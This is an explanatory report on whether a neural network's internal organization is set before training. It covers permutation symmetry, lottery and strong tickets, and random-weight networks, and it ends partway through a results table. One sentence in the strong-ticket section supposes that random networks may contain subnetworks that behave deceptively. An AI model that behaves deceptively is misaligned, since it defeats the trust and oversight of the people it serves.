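# How Much of a Trained Neural Network's Internal Organization Is Fixed Before Training

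## What it means for a network's organization to be fixed before training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Small networks have a few thousand weights and large language models have billions. The network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and produces another list, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. It computes this output in layers, each made of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies its incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The results then go to the next layer.

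Training is the search for useful values of the weights. The weights start out random, and so do the network's answers. The training program runs a small batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that is high when the answers are wrong. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. This step is called gradient descent, and training repeats it many thousands of times with new batches.

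Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each position, and every layer updates these lists. Each layer contains ordinary units as well as attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. For each position, a head scores how relevant the earlier positions are, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes information from those positions in those proportions. A head's weights determine both the scores and the information it moves, so different heads can do different things. In trained models, some heads attend almost entirely to the previous token. Others, called induction heads, attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, which lets the model continue a sequence that has already appeared once in the text.

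These functions emerge during training without a programmer assigning them, and researchers find them by examining the trained network. This report covers how much of their arrangement follows from what was in place before training began.

### What exists before the first update

A network's architecture, initialization, and training data are all set before training begins. The architecture consists of the layers, their widths, and how information passes between them. The initialization is the particular set of random weights the network starts with. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines an individual model by exactly these three things.

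A fourth influence, noise, begins only with training. The program usually shuffles the data, which randomizes the order of the examples and the contents of each batch. Some programs also alter the examples at random, or switch off random units at each step (dropout). Nearly all of this randomness comes from a random seed, a number from which the computer generates a repeatable sequence of random-looking numbers. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists the initial weights, the shuffling and dropout among the things a seed controls. A single seed often controls all of them.

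Setting a random seed does not control variation that comes from the hardware. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. Because computers round each intermediate sum, a different order gives a slightly different total. In one test of a single operation, *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) measured a difference of 0.003% in the output. Engineers can switch this variation off, but doing so reduces speed by about 15%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that once the experimenters had removed the other randomness, repeated runs on an ordinary processor agreed on every prediction, but some disagreement remained on specialized chips.

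Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) show in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* that a network's initial weights, like its architecture, can contain substantial built-in assumptions. They used meta-learning, which searches for starting weights from which a network can learn a whole family of tasks quickly. In one task, a network had to learn a rule about colored shapes from five labelled examples. Starting from random weights, four kinds of architecture reached accuracies between 64% and 73% after 200 updates, depending on the architecture and the input format. Starting from meta-learned weights, all of them reached between 82% and 86% after a single update, and the gap between best and worst shrank from about ten points to under four. The experiment shows how much initial weights can contain, but ordinary random weights have had no such preparation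 and may contain far less.

### Which functions, at what depth, in which unit, and when

Someone who says a network's organization is "fixed" before training could mean several things. For a transformer with 12 layers of 8 attention heads that will be trained on English text, they could mean that it is already settled whether induction heads will develop, at what depth, in which of the 8 heads of that layer, or after how much training. Evidence about one of these can be useless for another. For example, even if every run of an architecture develops induction heads early in training, they could be in head 3 in one run and head 7 in another. In Trott's measurements on Pythia, a family of small open language models, heads that attend to the previous token appeared at a consistent time but in less consistent places.

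A related difficulty comes up in comparing two trained networks, since one has to decide what counts as the same mechanism. Trott proposes five axes of correspondence:

- **Functional**: components in both networks do the same thing, wherever they sit.
- **Positional**: they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth, such as halfway through.
- **Developmental**: they appear at a similar point in training, for instance after two billion tokens.
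- **Relational**: they connect to other components in the same way, as an induction head works together with a head that attends to the previous token.
- **Configurational**: they correspond to the same region or geometric pattern in the space of weights or activations.

Trott regards only the functional match as strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same job. The positional axis covers only which layer a head is in, because a head's place within its layer is mathematically arbitrary in a standard transformer.

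### Why the exact unit is arbitrary

The heads of a layer work side by side, and the layer adds up their outputs. If $H_i(X)$ is the output of head $i$ on input $X$, a layer with eight heads computes

$$H_1(X) + H_2(X) + \dots + H_8(X).$$

An attention layer sums the contributions of its heads, so their order doesn't affect the result. Exchanging all the weights of head 3 with all the weights of head 7 leaves the layer's output the same for every possible input. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) sets out this property, called permutation symmetry, in full. Eight heads can be ordered in 8! = 40,320 ways, so a layer with eight heads has 40,320 equivalent arrangements of its weights, and a network with 12 such layers has 40,320¹², or about 10⁵⁵. The same symmetry applies to ordinary units, provided that a unit's incoming and outgoing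 weights move together; *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the corresponding formula.

Training preserves a reordering of heads. If we copy a random initialization and exchange heads 3 and 7 in the copy, both networks give the same outputs and so have the same loss. The update for head 3 in the original therefore equals the update for head 7 in the copy. After one step the copy is still the original with two heads exchanged, and the same is true after every later step. If an induction head forms in head 3 of the original, it forms in head 7 of the copy. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves this for layers of ordinary units under gradient descent, provided both networks see the same batches. *From MLP to NeoMLP* (2024) draws the same corollary for a transformer-based design,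 that the two trained networks would be identical up to the reordering.

A standard initialization draws the weights of every head in a layer from the same distribution, so the original and the copy were equally likely starting points. For someone who knows only the architecture and the data, a layer's single induction head has a 1 in 8 chance of being in any given position. Studying the data further won't improve those odds, because only a difference in the initial weights or in the training noise can favor one head over another. *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (2018) makes the general version of this argument for simple layered networks, where units that start with identically distributed weights remain statistically interchangeable throughout training.

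This reasoning does not extend to depth. Layers use the outputs of earlier layers, so swapping two of them generally changes the network's output, and the architecture and data may well determine the depth at which a function appears. In a few unusual architectures, a head's position within its layer also matters.

Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, tested what happens when the initialization doesn't distinguish between units in the same layer. They built an image classifier, ConstNet, in which almost all weights started at zero and all the features in a layer were identical. Identical units receive identical updates, so they should never separate if the computation is deterministic. Under that condition, the network reached only 24.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes. When the graphics processor added numbers in its usual variable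 order, rounding differences alone were enough to separate the units, and the network reached 95.37%, compared with 95.40% for ConstNet with ordinary random weights.

The initial weights in that network cannot have specified which unit would do what, yet it classified images about as well as the randomly initialized one. Its training lagged by a few passes through the data, sometimes stalled at the start, and failed completely at high learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each update). But good final accuracy evidently did not depend on a division of labor among the starting features.

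### Determined is weaker than predictable

The training noise can also be held constant, down to the rounding. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how small changes to the initial weights affect training, uses this setting and treats training as a dynamical system whose outcome depends only on the initial weights. In this sense, everything about the trained network is fixed in advance, including which head becomes an induction head. But saying so is not very informative if the only way to learn the outcome is to run the training. A more useful claim would be that one can predict from the initial weights what will form where, with much less computation than training the network takes.

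The first claim does not imply the second. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) analyzes a minimal network in which starting points with different outcomes are so finely intermixed that knowing the start more precisely barely helps predict the outcome. If the initial weights are known to within a distance $\varepsilon$, the share of starting points whose outcome is still uncertain shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is called the uncertainty exponent. With $\alpha = 1$, knowing the weights ten times more precisely cuts this share by 90%. The paper derives an exponent close to zero. If it were 0.01, knowing them a million times more precisely would cut the share by only about 13%. This result concerns which final outcome a very small model reaches, and it may not apply to coarser facts about large networks, such as whether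 they develop induction heads at all.

Researchers can also predict how a network will develop without examining its initial weights. If every previous run of an architecture on a dataset developed a particular function by about the same training step, the next run probably will too, whatever its seed.

### Holding one factor constant

The basic experiment is to train a network several times, keeping some factors the same and varying others. If only the seed varies, whatever recurs in every run comes from the architecture, the data or the training settings, and whatever differs comes from the seed or the hardware. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same CIFAR-10 image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. At the longest, the architecture and data nearly determined overall accuracy, which had a standard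 deviation across runs of about 0.15 percentage points. Answers for individual images could still vary a lot between runs, and the networks classified one image correctly in 36.2% of them.

Studies that separate the effects of initialization and data order have conflicting results. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* found that fixing the data order alone did not reduce disagreement between runs, while fixing it together with the initialization did. Jordan cites work by Bouthillier and colleagues in which data order mattered more than initialization. One difficulty is that training can magnify tiny differences, so two runs with the same initial weights may end far apart because of any other difference between them. If a feature varies with the initialization but survives changes in data order, that is good evidence that the initial weights fixed it. The initial weights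 may still have influenced a feature that does not survive those changes, if later noise hid their effect.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the main resource for language models. It provides ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with the same text and settings. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the make-up of the batches, so nobody can attribute a difference between two of these runs to initialization alone. The model card for *pythia 160m seed1*, from EleutherAI, the research group behind the Pythia models, describes extra variants meant to separate the two effects. "Weight-seed" models vary only the initial weights, and "data-seed" models vary only the data order.

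The weight-seed models do not work as described. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared the saved versions and found new random weights at step 0, but by step 1 the original model's weights had replaced them exactly. These models therefore share both initialization and data order with the original. However, the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight updates, keeps running averages of past gradients, and these still included a gradient from the discarded weights. By the end of training, the weight-seed models were nonetheless about as far from the original, in distance between weights, as models with a different data order.

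*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these variants to compare the effects of data order and initialization, and suggested that its results might be somewhat more sensitive to data order. That suggestion is now unsupported because the paper's initialization comparison did not vary the initialization.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also describes a rerun of the original model with the same seeds and training software version, but on 8 graphics processors instead of 32. One way to gauge how closely two models are related is to measure how strongly one picks up a preference from the other's unrelated output. By that measure, the rerun was only about as close to the original as a model with the same initial weights but a different data order. A study that varies only the initialization therefore also needs a control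 that repeats training with nothing deliberately changed, to show how much of the difference would have arisen anyway.

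## Lottery tickets: useful subnetworks in the initial weights

Most trained networks still work after losing most of their weights. Pruning, which usually means setting the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, can remove more than 90% of a network's weights without harming accuracy. But if the sparse network that remains is trained from scratch with new random weights, it learns more slowly than the full network and ends up less accurate.

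In 2018 two researchers at MIT reset the surviving connections to the random values they had held before training, and the sparse network then learned as well as the full one. They proposed that the initial weights already contained a subnetwork well placed to learn. This is the best-known claim that part of a trained network's organization exists before training, and later experiments have narrowed it considerably.

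### Train, prune, reset, repeat

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used a procedure now known as iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give a network random initial weights $\theta_0$ and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove a fixed share of the weights, typically the 20% closest to zero. Record the choice in a mask $m$, a list with a one for every weight kept and a zero for every weight removed.
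4. Set the surviving weights back to their saved initial values. The sparse network now has weights $m \odot \theta_0$, where $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry.
5. Train the sparse network, keeping the removed weights at zero, and go back to step 3.

Pruning 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves about 21% of the original weights after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen. The sparse network is a winning ticket if it matches the full network's accuracy without needing more training steps. According to the hypothesis, every randomly initialized, densely connected network contains a winning ticket.

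The smallest network in the study, Lenet-300-100, classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The other three in the table below classify CIFAR-10 images and are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The table gives the best results from pruning, with the share of weights remaining at that point. Speed means how early the network reached its lowest loss on images held out of training.

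| Network | Weights in the full network | Largest gain in speed | Largest gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet-300-100 | 266,000 | 38% earlier (21% left) | 0.3 points (13.5% left) |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times faster (8.8% left) | 3.4 points (4.6% left) |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times faster (9.2% left) | 3.5 points (11.1% left) |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times faster (15.1% left) | 3.3 points (26.4% left) |

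The pruned Lenet outperformed the full network until only 3.6% of its weights remained, when it matched the full network's performance. The pruned convolutional networks outperformed their full versions down to about 2% of their weights.

To test whether the initial values mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask and drew new random values for the surviving weights. In Lenet, these networks began to lose accuracy with 21% of the weights left, while the tickets did not until 2.9% were left. At 21%, the tickets learned 2.5 times faster and were half a percentage point more accurate. The mask alone also seemed to help, since moderately pruned versions of Conv-2 and Conv-4 kept or improved their accuracy with new random weights.

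Frankle and Carbin found that the ticket's weights moved further during training than the other weights did. This is evidence against the possible explanation that the ticket's weights started close to their final values.

The fresh-weights control shows that a mask depends on the initial weights it was found with, but it doesn't show that some sets of initial weights are better than others. The mask came from a training run that began at $\theta_0$, so we shouldn't expect it to fit other weights as well. Other initial weights have their own tickets, which the procedure consistently found when the experimenters repeated it from new starting points. Permutation symmetry leads to the same conclusion. If we reorder the units of $\theta_0$ but not the mask, the full network learns just as well, but the mask now removes different weights and would probably do about as badly as it does on fresh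 ones.

Frankle and Carbin also made a bolder conjecture, which they said they had not tested. They proposed that gradient descent in a full network finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork. This would explain why large networks are easier to train, since they contain more candidate subnetworks.

### Higher learning rates weaken the effect

The same study included two deeper networks, closer to those used in practice, and their results depended more on the training settings. One was VGG-19, which has 20 million weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, a usual choice for this network, its pruned versions did no better with their original initial weights than with new random ones. At 0.01 the original weights did better, although the pruned networks still performed slightly worse than the full one. At 0.1, tickets appeared only with warmup, which meant raising the learning rate gradually from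 zero over the first 10,000 steps. For the other network, a small version of ResNet-18, the experimenters found no settings that produced tickets at 0.1.

Zhuang Liu and colleagues reached a more skeptical conclusion at about the same time, in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. They found that, with a commonly used large learning rate, the original initial weights led to no better accuracy than new random ones. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this for VGG-19 with up to 80% of its weights removed, but replied that the initial weights start to matter beyond that point. They reported tickets with as few as 1.5% of the weights left. Part of the disagreement was therefore about how far to prune, since a network with millions of spare weights can lose most of them and still learn from almost any initial weights.

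Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Lottery Ticket Preserves Weight Correlation*, examined why the learning rate matters. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 five times under each condition. At a learning rate of 0.01, the full network reached 89.6% accuracy, and the tickets beat fresh weights at every level of pruning, reaching 90.0% at best. At 0.1, the full network reached 91.7%. The tickets did about as well as fresh weights, and neither matched the full network at any useful level of pruning.

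Ning Liu and colleagues argue that when training is slow, the final weights still reflect the initial ones. They measured how much the largest weights in each layer before training overlapped with the largest after training. If training had thoroughly reshuffled the ranking, the top halves would overlap by about 50%. The overlap was notably higher at a learning rate of 0.01 than at 0.1. This is compatible with the finding that ticket weights move further than others, because a weight can move a long way and keep its rank. Liu and colleagues conclude that winning tickets are largely a symptom of insufficient training.

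This is a strong objection to using tickets to get accurate networks, since even the best ticket at the low learning rate was less accurate than the full network at the high rate. But with a small change to the procedure, tickets can also be found at high learning rates.

### When the ticket is settled

The change, which Frankle and several coauthors introduced in 2019, is called rewinding, and it resets the surviving weights to the values they had a little way into training. In *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022) measured how far into training the reset point has to be. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, rewinding to step 400 gave sparse networks that matched the full one across a wide range of sparsities. Two larger networks on harder image datasets needed 800 steps. These steps made up only 0.6% to 2.6% of the training run, but they were necessary, because when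 the weights were reset to step 0, accuracy fell rapidly as more weights were pruned.

For networks like these, the random initial weights do not determine a ticket, or at least not one that this procedure can find, and the network must first train for a few hundred updates. Frankle and colleagues suggested a plausible reason in 2020. They found that a pruned network tends to match the full one when its training has become stable, meaning that two copies trained on differently ordered data end up with almost no loss barrier between them. Before then, the order of the data can still send training towards a different solution, and a mask computed from one run may be of little use in the next.

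The initial weights could still have an influence, because training produces the weights at step 400 by updating those at step 0, and 400 updates may not change them much. But a researcher who has only the initial weights lacks something that the early data supplies.

Paul and colleagues tried to find out what that is by changing only the data used in the early phase. They ranked training images by difficulty, using the average gap between the correct label and the predictions of ten networks early in training. They ran the early phase for half the usual number of steps, which is too short when it uses all the data. A small random sample, between 4% and 28% of the images depending on the dataset, did at least as well as all of them. The easiest images did better still, producing a matching ticket in half the usual steps. The hardest images did worse, and on CIFAR-10 they were little better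 than skipping the early phase.

Correct labels also mattered in the early phase. When the experimenters randomized half the labels, the resulting starting point was no better than random initial weights. Training on only the easiest images avoided this problem, since mislabelled images count as hard and are excluded. The early phase seems to supply fairly coarse information about the task, which a few thousand easy images can contain. This information might not have to come from labels, since Frankle and colleagues had earlier replaced the phase with a much longer period of training without labels.

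*Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports a similar delay in sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split another model's activations into interpretable features. At step 46 of 20,000, the features' state had almost no correlation (0.03) with their final state. By step 1,000, ranking the features helped to identify the ones that would do best.

### What a ticket preserves

In most networks it's hard to say what a ticket consists of, beyond a list of weights. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) studies networks small enough to interpret. The networks learn a logical formula over several groups of four inputs, which is true when every input in at least one group is on. After training, the weights connecting a hidden unit to a group often form a recognizable pattern of signs. Four positive weights make the unit respond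 when the whole group is on. Units that count as evidence against the formula being true tend to have one positive weight and three negative ones.

These patterns can be used to measure how much of the solution was present at the start. The experimenters trained a network with 32 hidden units, chose half of its first-layer weights to keep, and reset them to their initial values. They counted a pattern as nearly present if at most one of its four signs was wrong. Of the places where the ticket had a pattern after retraining, 69% nearly had it at the reset, compared with 55% under a random mask of the same size. The ticket had no more near-patterns overall, since about 37% of all places had one under either mask, but they were better matched to the places where patterns would form.

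The 55% is well above 37%, so even without a carefully chosen mask, training tends to complete patterns that are almost present in the random initial weights. In this small setting, the initial weights influence which patterns form where.

The initial weights do not determine which unit carries each pattern, however. Even with the same initial weights and a mask derived from the full network, retraining the ticket re-created only 53% of that network's patterns in the same hidden unit, compared with 20% under the random mask. The share was higher when a match in any unit counted. In one example, retraining moved a pattern from a unit that carried several to a less crowded one. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a family of functions but leaves some freedom in which units perform them. They caution that these results come from small networks computing logical formulas and may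 not carry over to larger ones.

### Subnetworks that work without weight training

Winning tickets still need training, but strong tickets are subnetworks that already perform well with their random initial weights unchanged. In 2019 Zhou and colleagues found masks that made untrained networks much more accurate than guessing, and in 2020 Ramanujan and colleagues extended this to large networks with an algorithm called edge-popup.

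Edge-popup gives every weight in the network a score and trains only the scores, leaving the weights at their initial values. At each step it keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer, switches off the rest, and runs a batch of training images through what remains. It then calculates how to change the scores to lower the loss. Gradient descent can't directly handle the all-or-nothing choice of keeping or removing a weight, so the algorithm does this calculation as if the choice were smooth.

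Ramanujan and colleagues found a subnetwork in a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights that was as accurate on ImageNet as a fully trained ResNet-34, a smaller network (recounted in Tsayag and Lindenbaum, 2026, *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*). ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

Tsayag and Lindenbaum replaced the all-or-nothing choice with adjustable gates that can take values between zero and one during the search. On CIFAR-10, their method reached 88% accuracy with a random Wide ResNet-50 after removing 90.5% of the weights, while edge-popup needed to keep half of the weights to reach the same accuracy. In their tests on two image transformers, a random Swin-T with half its weights removed reached 80%, compared with 87% for a fully trained one, and a random ViT-base with 90% removed reached 76%.

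### Why random networks contain strong tickets

In 2020, Malach and colleagues gave the first proof that large enough networks contain strong tickets. They showed that, with high probability, a large random network can be pruned into a close approximation of any given smaller network. Kumar and Natale (2025), in *Quantization vs Pruning*, describe how later proofs reduced the size required. For a target network of width $d$ and depth $\ell$, the original proof used a random network twice as deep, with a width on the order of $d^5\ell^2$. Pensia and colleagues, among others, reduced the width to the order of $d\log(d\ell)$. For a target with five layers of 100 units, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the width from 250 billion units per layer to about 620.

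The improvement rests on the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Suppose the target network has a connection of weight 0.62 from an input to an output. The random network has a layer of hidden units between the two, and each hidden unit provides a route from the input to the output. The strength of a route is the product of the two random weights along it. Say that six routes have these strengths:

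$$0.83,\quad 0.56,\quad 0.29,\quad 0.12,\quad -0.47,\quad -0.91$$

No single route has a strength of 0.62, but pruning can keep several routes at once, and their strengths add up. Keeping four of them gives $0.83 + 0.56 + 0.12 - 0.91 = 0.60$, which is close. If the network has two more routes, with strengths 0.74 and −0.35, then $0.56 + 0.29 + 0.12 - 0.35 = 0.62$ exactly.

Six routes allow 64 combinations and eight allow 256. Each additional route doubles the number of available sums, so the number of routes needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. The full proof repeats this for every connection in the target. It also needs separate routes for positive and negative inputs, because the hidden units replace negative sums with zero. Each layer of the target requires two random layers, so the random network is twice as deep.

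Attention heads posed a new difficulty. A head uses one weight matrix to turn the current position into a "query" and another to turn each earlier position into a "key", and multiplies the two to get its relevance scores. Approximating each matrix separately would fail, since pruning a single random matrix cannot in general produce an arbitrary one. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, noticed that the scores depend only on the product of the two matrices:

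$$(x^\top W_Q)(X W_K)^\top = x^\top \left(W_Q W_K^\top\right) X^\top.$$

Here $x$ is the current position, $X$ holds all the positions, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices. The random network can therefore use two matrices to imitate one, as in the earlier proofs, and needs no extra layers. The same method works for the two matrices that determine what information the head moves.

For inputs of dimension $d$ and a layer with $H$ heads, the hidden dimension of each random head must be on the order of $d\log(Hd^{3/2}/\epsilon)$ to keep the error below $\epsilon$, however long the text is. The proof extends to whole transformers, but only without the normalization layers that real transformers have. In a small synthetic test, the error shrank as $0.8\,e^{-0.06n}$, where $n$ is the hidden dimension, so adding about twelve dimensions halved it. Otsuka and colleagues also used edge-popup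 to search for strong tickets in random GPT-2 language models. They got lower loss when they multiplied the query and key weights by about 2.8, the scale the proof suggested.

### The mask carries information

The proofs cover any target of suitable size, not only the solution to the network's task. A random network that contains a digit classifier also contains one that gets every digit wrong and, by an argument that a later section examines, perhaps subnetworks that behave deceptively. The proofs give no reason to think that the random weights favor the useful ones. The mask determines which subnetwork is selected, and the algorithms above choose it using the training data, often with as many passes through the data as ordinary training would take.

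A count of the possible masks shows how much this choice can contain. Keeping exactly half of a million weights allows

$$\binom{1{,}000{,}000}{500{,}000} \approx 2^{999{,}990}$$

different masks, so specifying one takes about a million bits, or one bit per weight. Sparser masks contain fewer bits in total but more for each weight that survives: keeping 5% of a million weights takes about 286,000 bits, nearly six per surviving weight. The random weights contain very little by comparison: the seed is enough to regenerate them, so one could store a strong ticket as its seed and its mask. Almost everything that distinguishes it from a useless network is then in the mask.

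Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, turn this idea into a theory of why tickets are hard to find. They define a network's effective number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors, as

$$p_{\text{eff}} = (\text{weights kept}) + I(m; D),$$

where $I(m; D)$ is the mutual information between the mask and the training data, roughly the number of bits that the mask reveals about the data. A mask chosen without the data adds nothing, and the sparse network is really as small as it looks. A mask that comes from repeated training can add a great deal. They then extend an existing theorem about networks that fit noisy data so closely that they must have memorized some of the noise. If such a network has few effective parameters, its output has to change sharply in response to small changes in the input, which is probably bad for accuracy on new examples.

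On this account, a ticket effectively has more parameters than a randomly pruned network of the same size, because its mask also holds information. This would explain why tickets can exist at initialization but can't be found without training. The account is weakest on how much information real masks contain. The million bits are an upper limit, and Kumar and colleagues argue that iterative pruning captures a substantial share of them, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

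Some evidence suggests that the useful part can be much smaller. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) looked for tickets in networks that store a probability distribution for each weight. In two of the architectures, ResNet18 and VGG11, the ticket kept roughly the same accuracy when the experimenters shuffled the mask within each layer, and also when they drew new initial weights. Shuffling preserves only the share of weights kept in each layer, which a handful of numbers can describe. The original tickets were still the best in every configuration, so the exact choice of weights contributed something, though apparently not much in these two architectures.

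### Attempts to find tickets before training

If people could identify the ticket from the initial weights, they should be able to prune first and train only the small network. Researchers have proposed several quick ways to do this. SNIP estimates how much each initial weight affects the loss, while SynFlow uses no data. These methods produce much less accurate networks than iterative pruning does. Frankle and colleagues also found that shuffling the resulting masks within each layer did not reduce accuracy. Evidently the methods identify how much of each layer to keep, but little about which individual weights matter. Kumar and colleagues report that the methods that use data at initialization did no better than SynFlow.

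In a review of the field, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) consider the existence of tickets well supported, but judge that efforts to identify them before training have made limited progress and produced no practical method. They also doubt that current hardware could use scattered zero weights to speed up training, even if such a method existed. They cite Frankle himself, who said in 2023 that people should no longer research lottery tickets, although he thought the original paper still had lessons for how to do science.

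Later work has made tickets far cheaper to find. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, train the full network briefly and then freeze its weights. They search for a mask under which the sparse network gives nearly the same outputs as the full one, and only then train the sparse network. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and 1.44% of the weights kept, the results were as follows:

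| Method | Passes through the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative pruning with rewinding | 3,058 | 80.9% |
| Arora and Teuscher, full search | 320 | 80.3% |
| Arora and Teuscher, quick search | 180 | 79.0% |
| SynFlow | 161 | 70.2% |
| SNIP | 160 | 67.7% |

This avoids most of the computation that iterative pruning requires, but it doesn't find tickets before training. The initial phase lasted 3,000 steps, several times longer than the minimum that Paul and colleagues found for the same type of network, and the search for the mask used the training data throughout.

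Arora and Teuscher also ran a version of the search directly on untrained weights. The resulting tickets did better than copies with shuffled masks or fresh weights, especially at high sparsity. So a search can exploit details of a particular set of random weights, which SNIP and SynFlow failed to do, but it still has to learn the mask from labelled images. Tsayag and Lindenbaum present their gates as a way to prune before training, but the gates also learn from labelled images. They are trained for 30 to 100 passes while the weights remain untrained.

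Work on the small logical networks has come closest to identifying a ticket from the initial weights. Bebchuk and Shavit chose masks by measuring how near each place in the network was to one of the sign patterns that training would produce. They applied such rules at several points in the first 20 passes of training, including before the first update. Across all comparisons, the rules usually recovered more of the final patterns than SNIP, SynFlow or weight size did. But the rules require knowing which inputs form a group and which patterns training will favor, and nobody knows this in advance for an image classifier or a language model.

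## What networks with untrained random weights can do

A strong ticket keeps some of a network's random weights and removes the rest. Researchers can also keep every internal weight at its random value and train only the input or output layers. If such a network solves a task, its random internal layers contribute to the solution. Researchers have also looked for interpretable features in completely untrained networks and compared the networks' activity with recordings from human brains.

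### Random features

The simplest case is a network with one layer of $N$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \, g(w_i \cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w_i$ holds the incoming weights of unit $i$, and $g$ is a simple rule such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The $w_i$ are random and never change, and training adjusts only the output weights $a_i$. Each $g(w_i \cdot x)$ is a fixed function of the input, known as a random feature, and the output is a weighted sum of these functions.

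To see why this can fit many functions, take an input that is a single number between 0 and 1, and give each unit a random threshold (which is the same as adding a constant to the input). Suppose there are three units, with thresholds at 0, 0.3 and 0.7. With suitable output weights, their sum is

$$f(x) = 0.3\max(0,\,x) + 0.7\max(0,\,x-0.3) + 0.7\max(0,\,x-0.7).$$

This is a line with bends at 0.3 and 0.7. It equals $x^2$ exactly at 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and stays within 0.04 of it in between. Other output weights give other curves with bends at the same points. More units add more bends, and with enough units the sum can closely follow any continuous curve. The thresholds don't have to suit the target, as long as there are enough of them to cover the range.

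The output weights are also easy to find because the output depends linearly on them. With a squared-error loss, this means gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor solution. If the network has as many independent features as training examples, some choice of $a_i$ fits every example exactly.

Random features can work poorly on high-dimensional inputs. Suppose the right answer depends on a single direction in a 1,000-dimensional input. A random $w_i$ is almost perpendicular to that direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.03, so nearly every feature depends mostly on irrelevant parts of the input. Ordinary training can turn the $w_i$ towards the useful direction, whereas a random-feature network may need an enormous number of units.

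In a random-feature network, the division of labor among the hidden units is completely fixed before training. Unit 12 computes the same function at the end as it did at the start. Something close to this can happen even when every weight is free to change. If the weights $\theta$ stay close to their initial values $\theta_0$, the network's output is approximately

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_j (\theta_j - \theta_{0,j})\, \frac{\partial f(x;\theta_0)}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

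The derivatives depend only on the initial weights, so they act as fixed random features, and the weight changes play the role of the $a_i$. Chizat and colleagues called this lazy training in 2019. Many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in the output, even though the internal features barely change.

Random features did well in early work on images. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) recounts that in 2009 Jarrett and colleagues trained only a linear combination of the outputs of a random one-layer convolutional network. It performed about as well on image tasks as fully trained networks of the time. In 2011, Saxe and colleagues found that the choice of architecture affected performance more than training the weights did.

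### Transformers with a frozen interior

Zhong and Andreas ran a similar experiment on transformers, with tasks that call for a procedure rather than visual features. They froze all attention heads and ordinary units at their random initial values. They trained only three tables: the token embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers; the positional embeddings, which do the same for each position in the text; and the unembedding, which turns the final list into a score for each possible next token.

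These tables cannot solve the tasks alone, because each embedding depends on only one token or one position. Any step that combines two tokens has to happen in the frozen layers. The tasks were:

- **Modular addition**: add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199.
- **Needle in a haystack**: read up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then give the value that followed a particular marker.
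- **Decimal addition**: add two ten-digit numbers, digit by digit.
- **Parenthesis balancing**: decide whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

The transformers had two layers and a width of 1,024, meaning that each position was represented by 1,024 numbers. With all three tables trained, they solved every task perfectly. The frozen layers held about 25 million weights, so the trained tables made up 0.4% to 2.4% of the network, depending on the task. The results table below gives the median test accuracy over ten random initializations, with different parts trained.

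| Task | All three tables | Unembedding only | Both embeddings only | Token embeddings and unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 17.7% | 100% | 98.5% |
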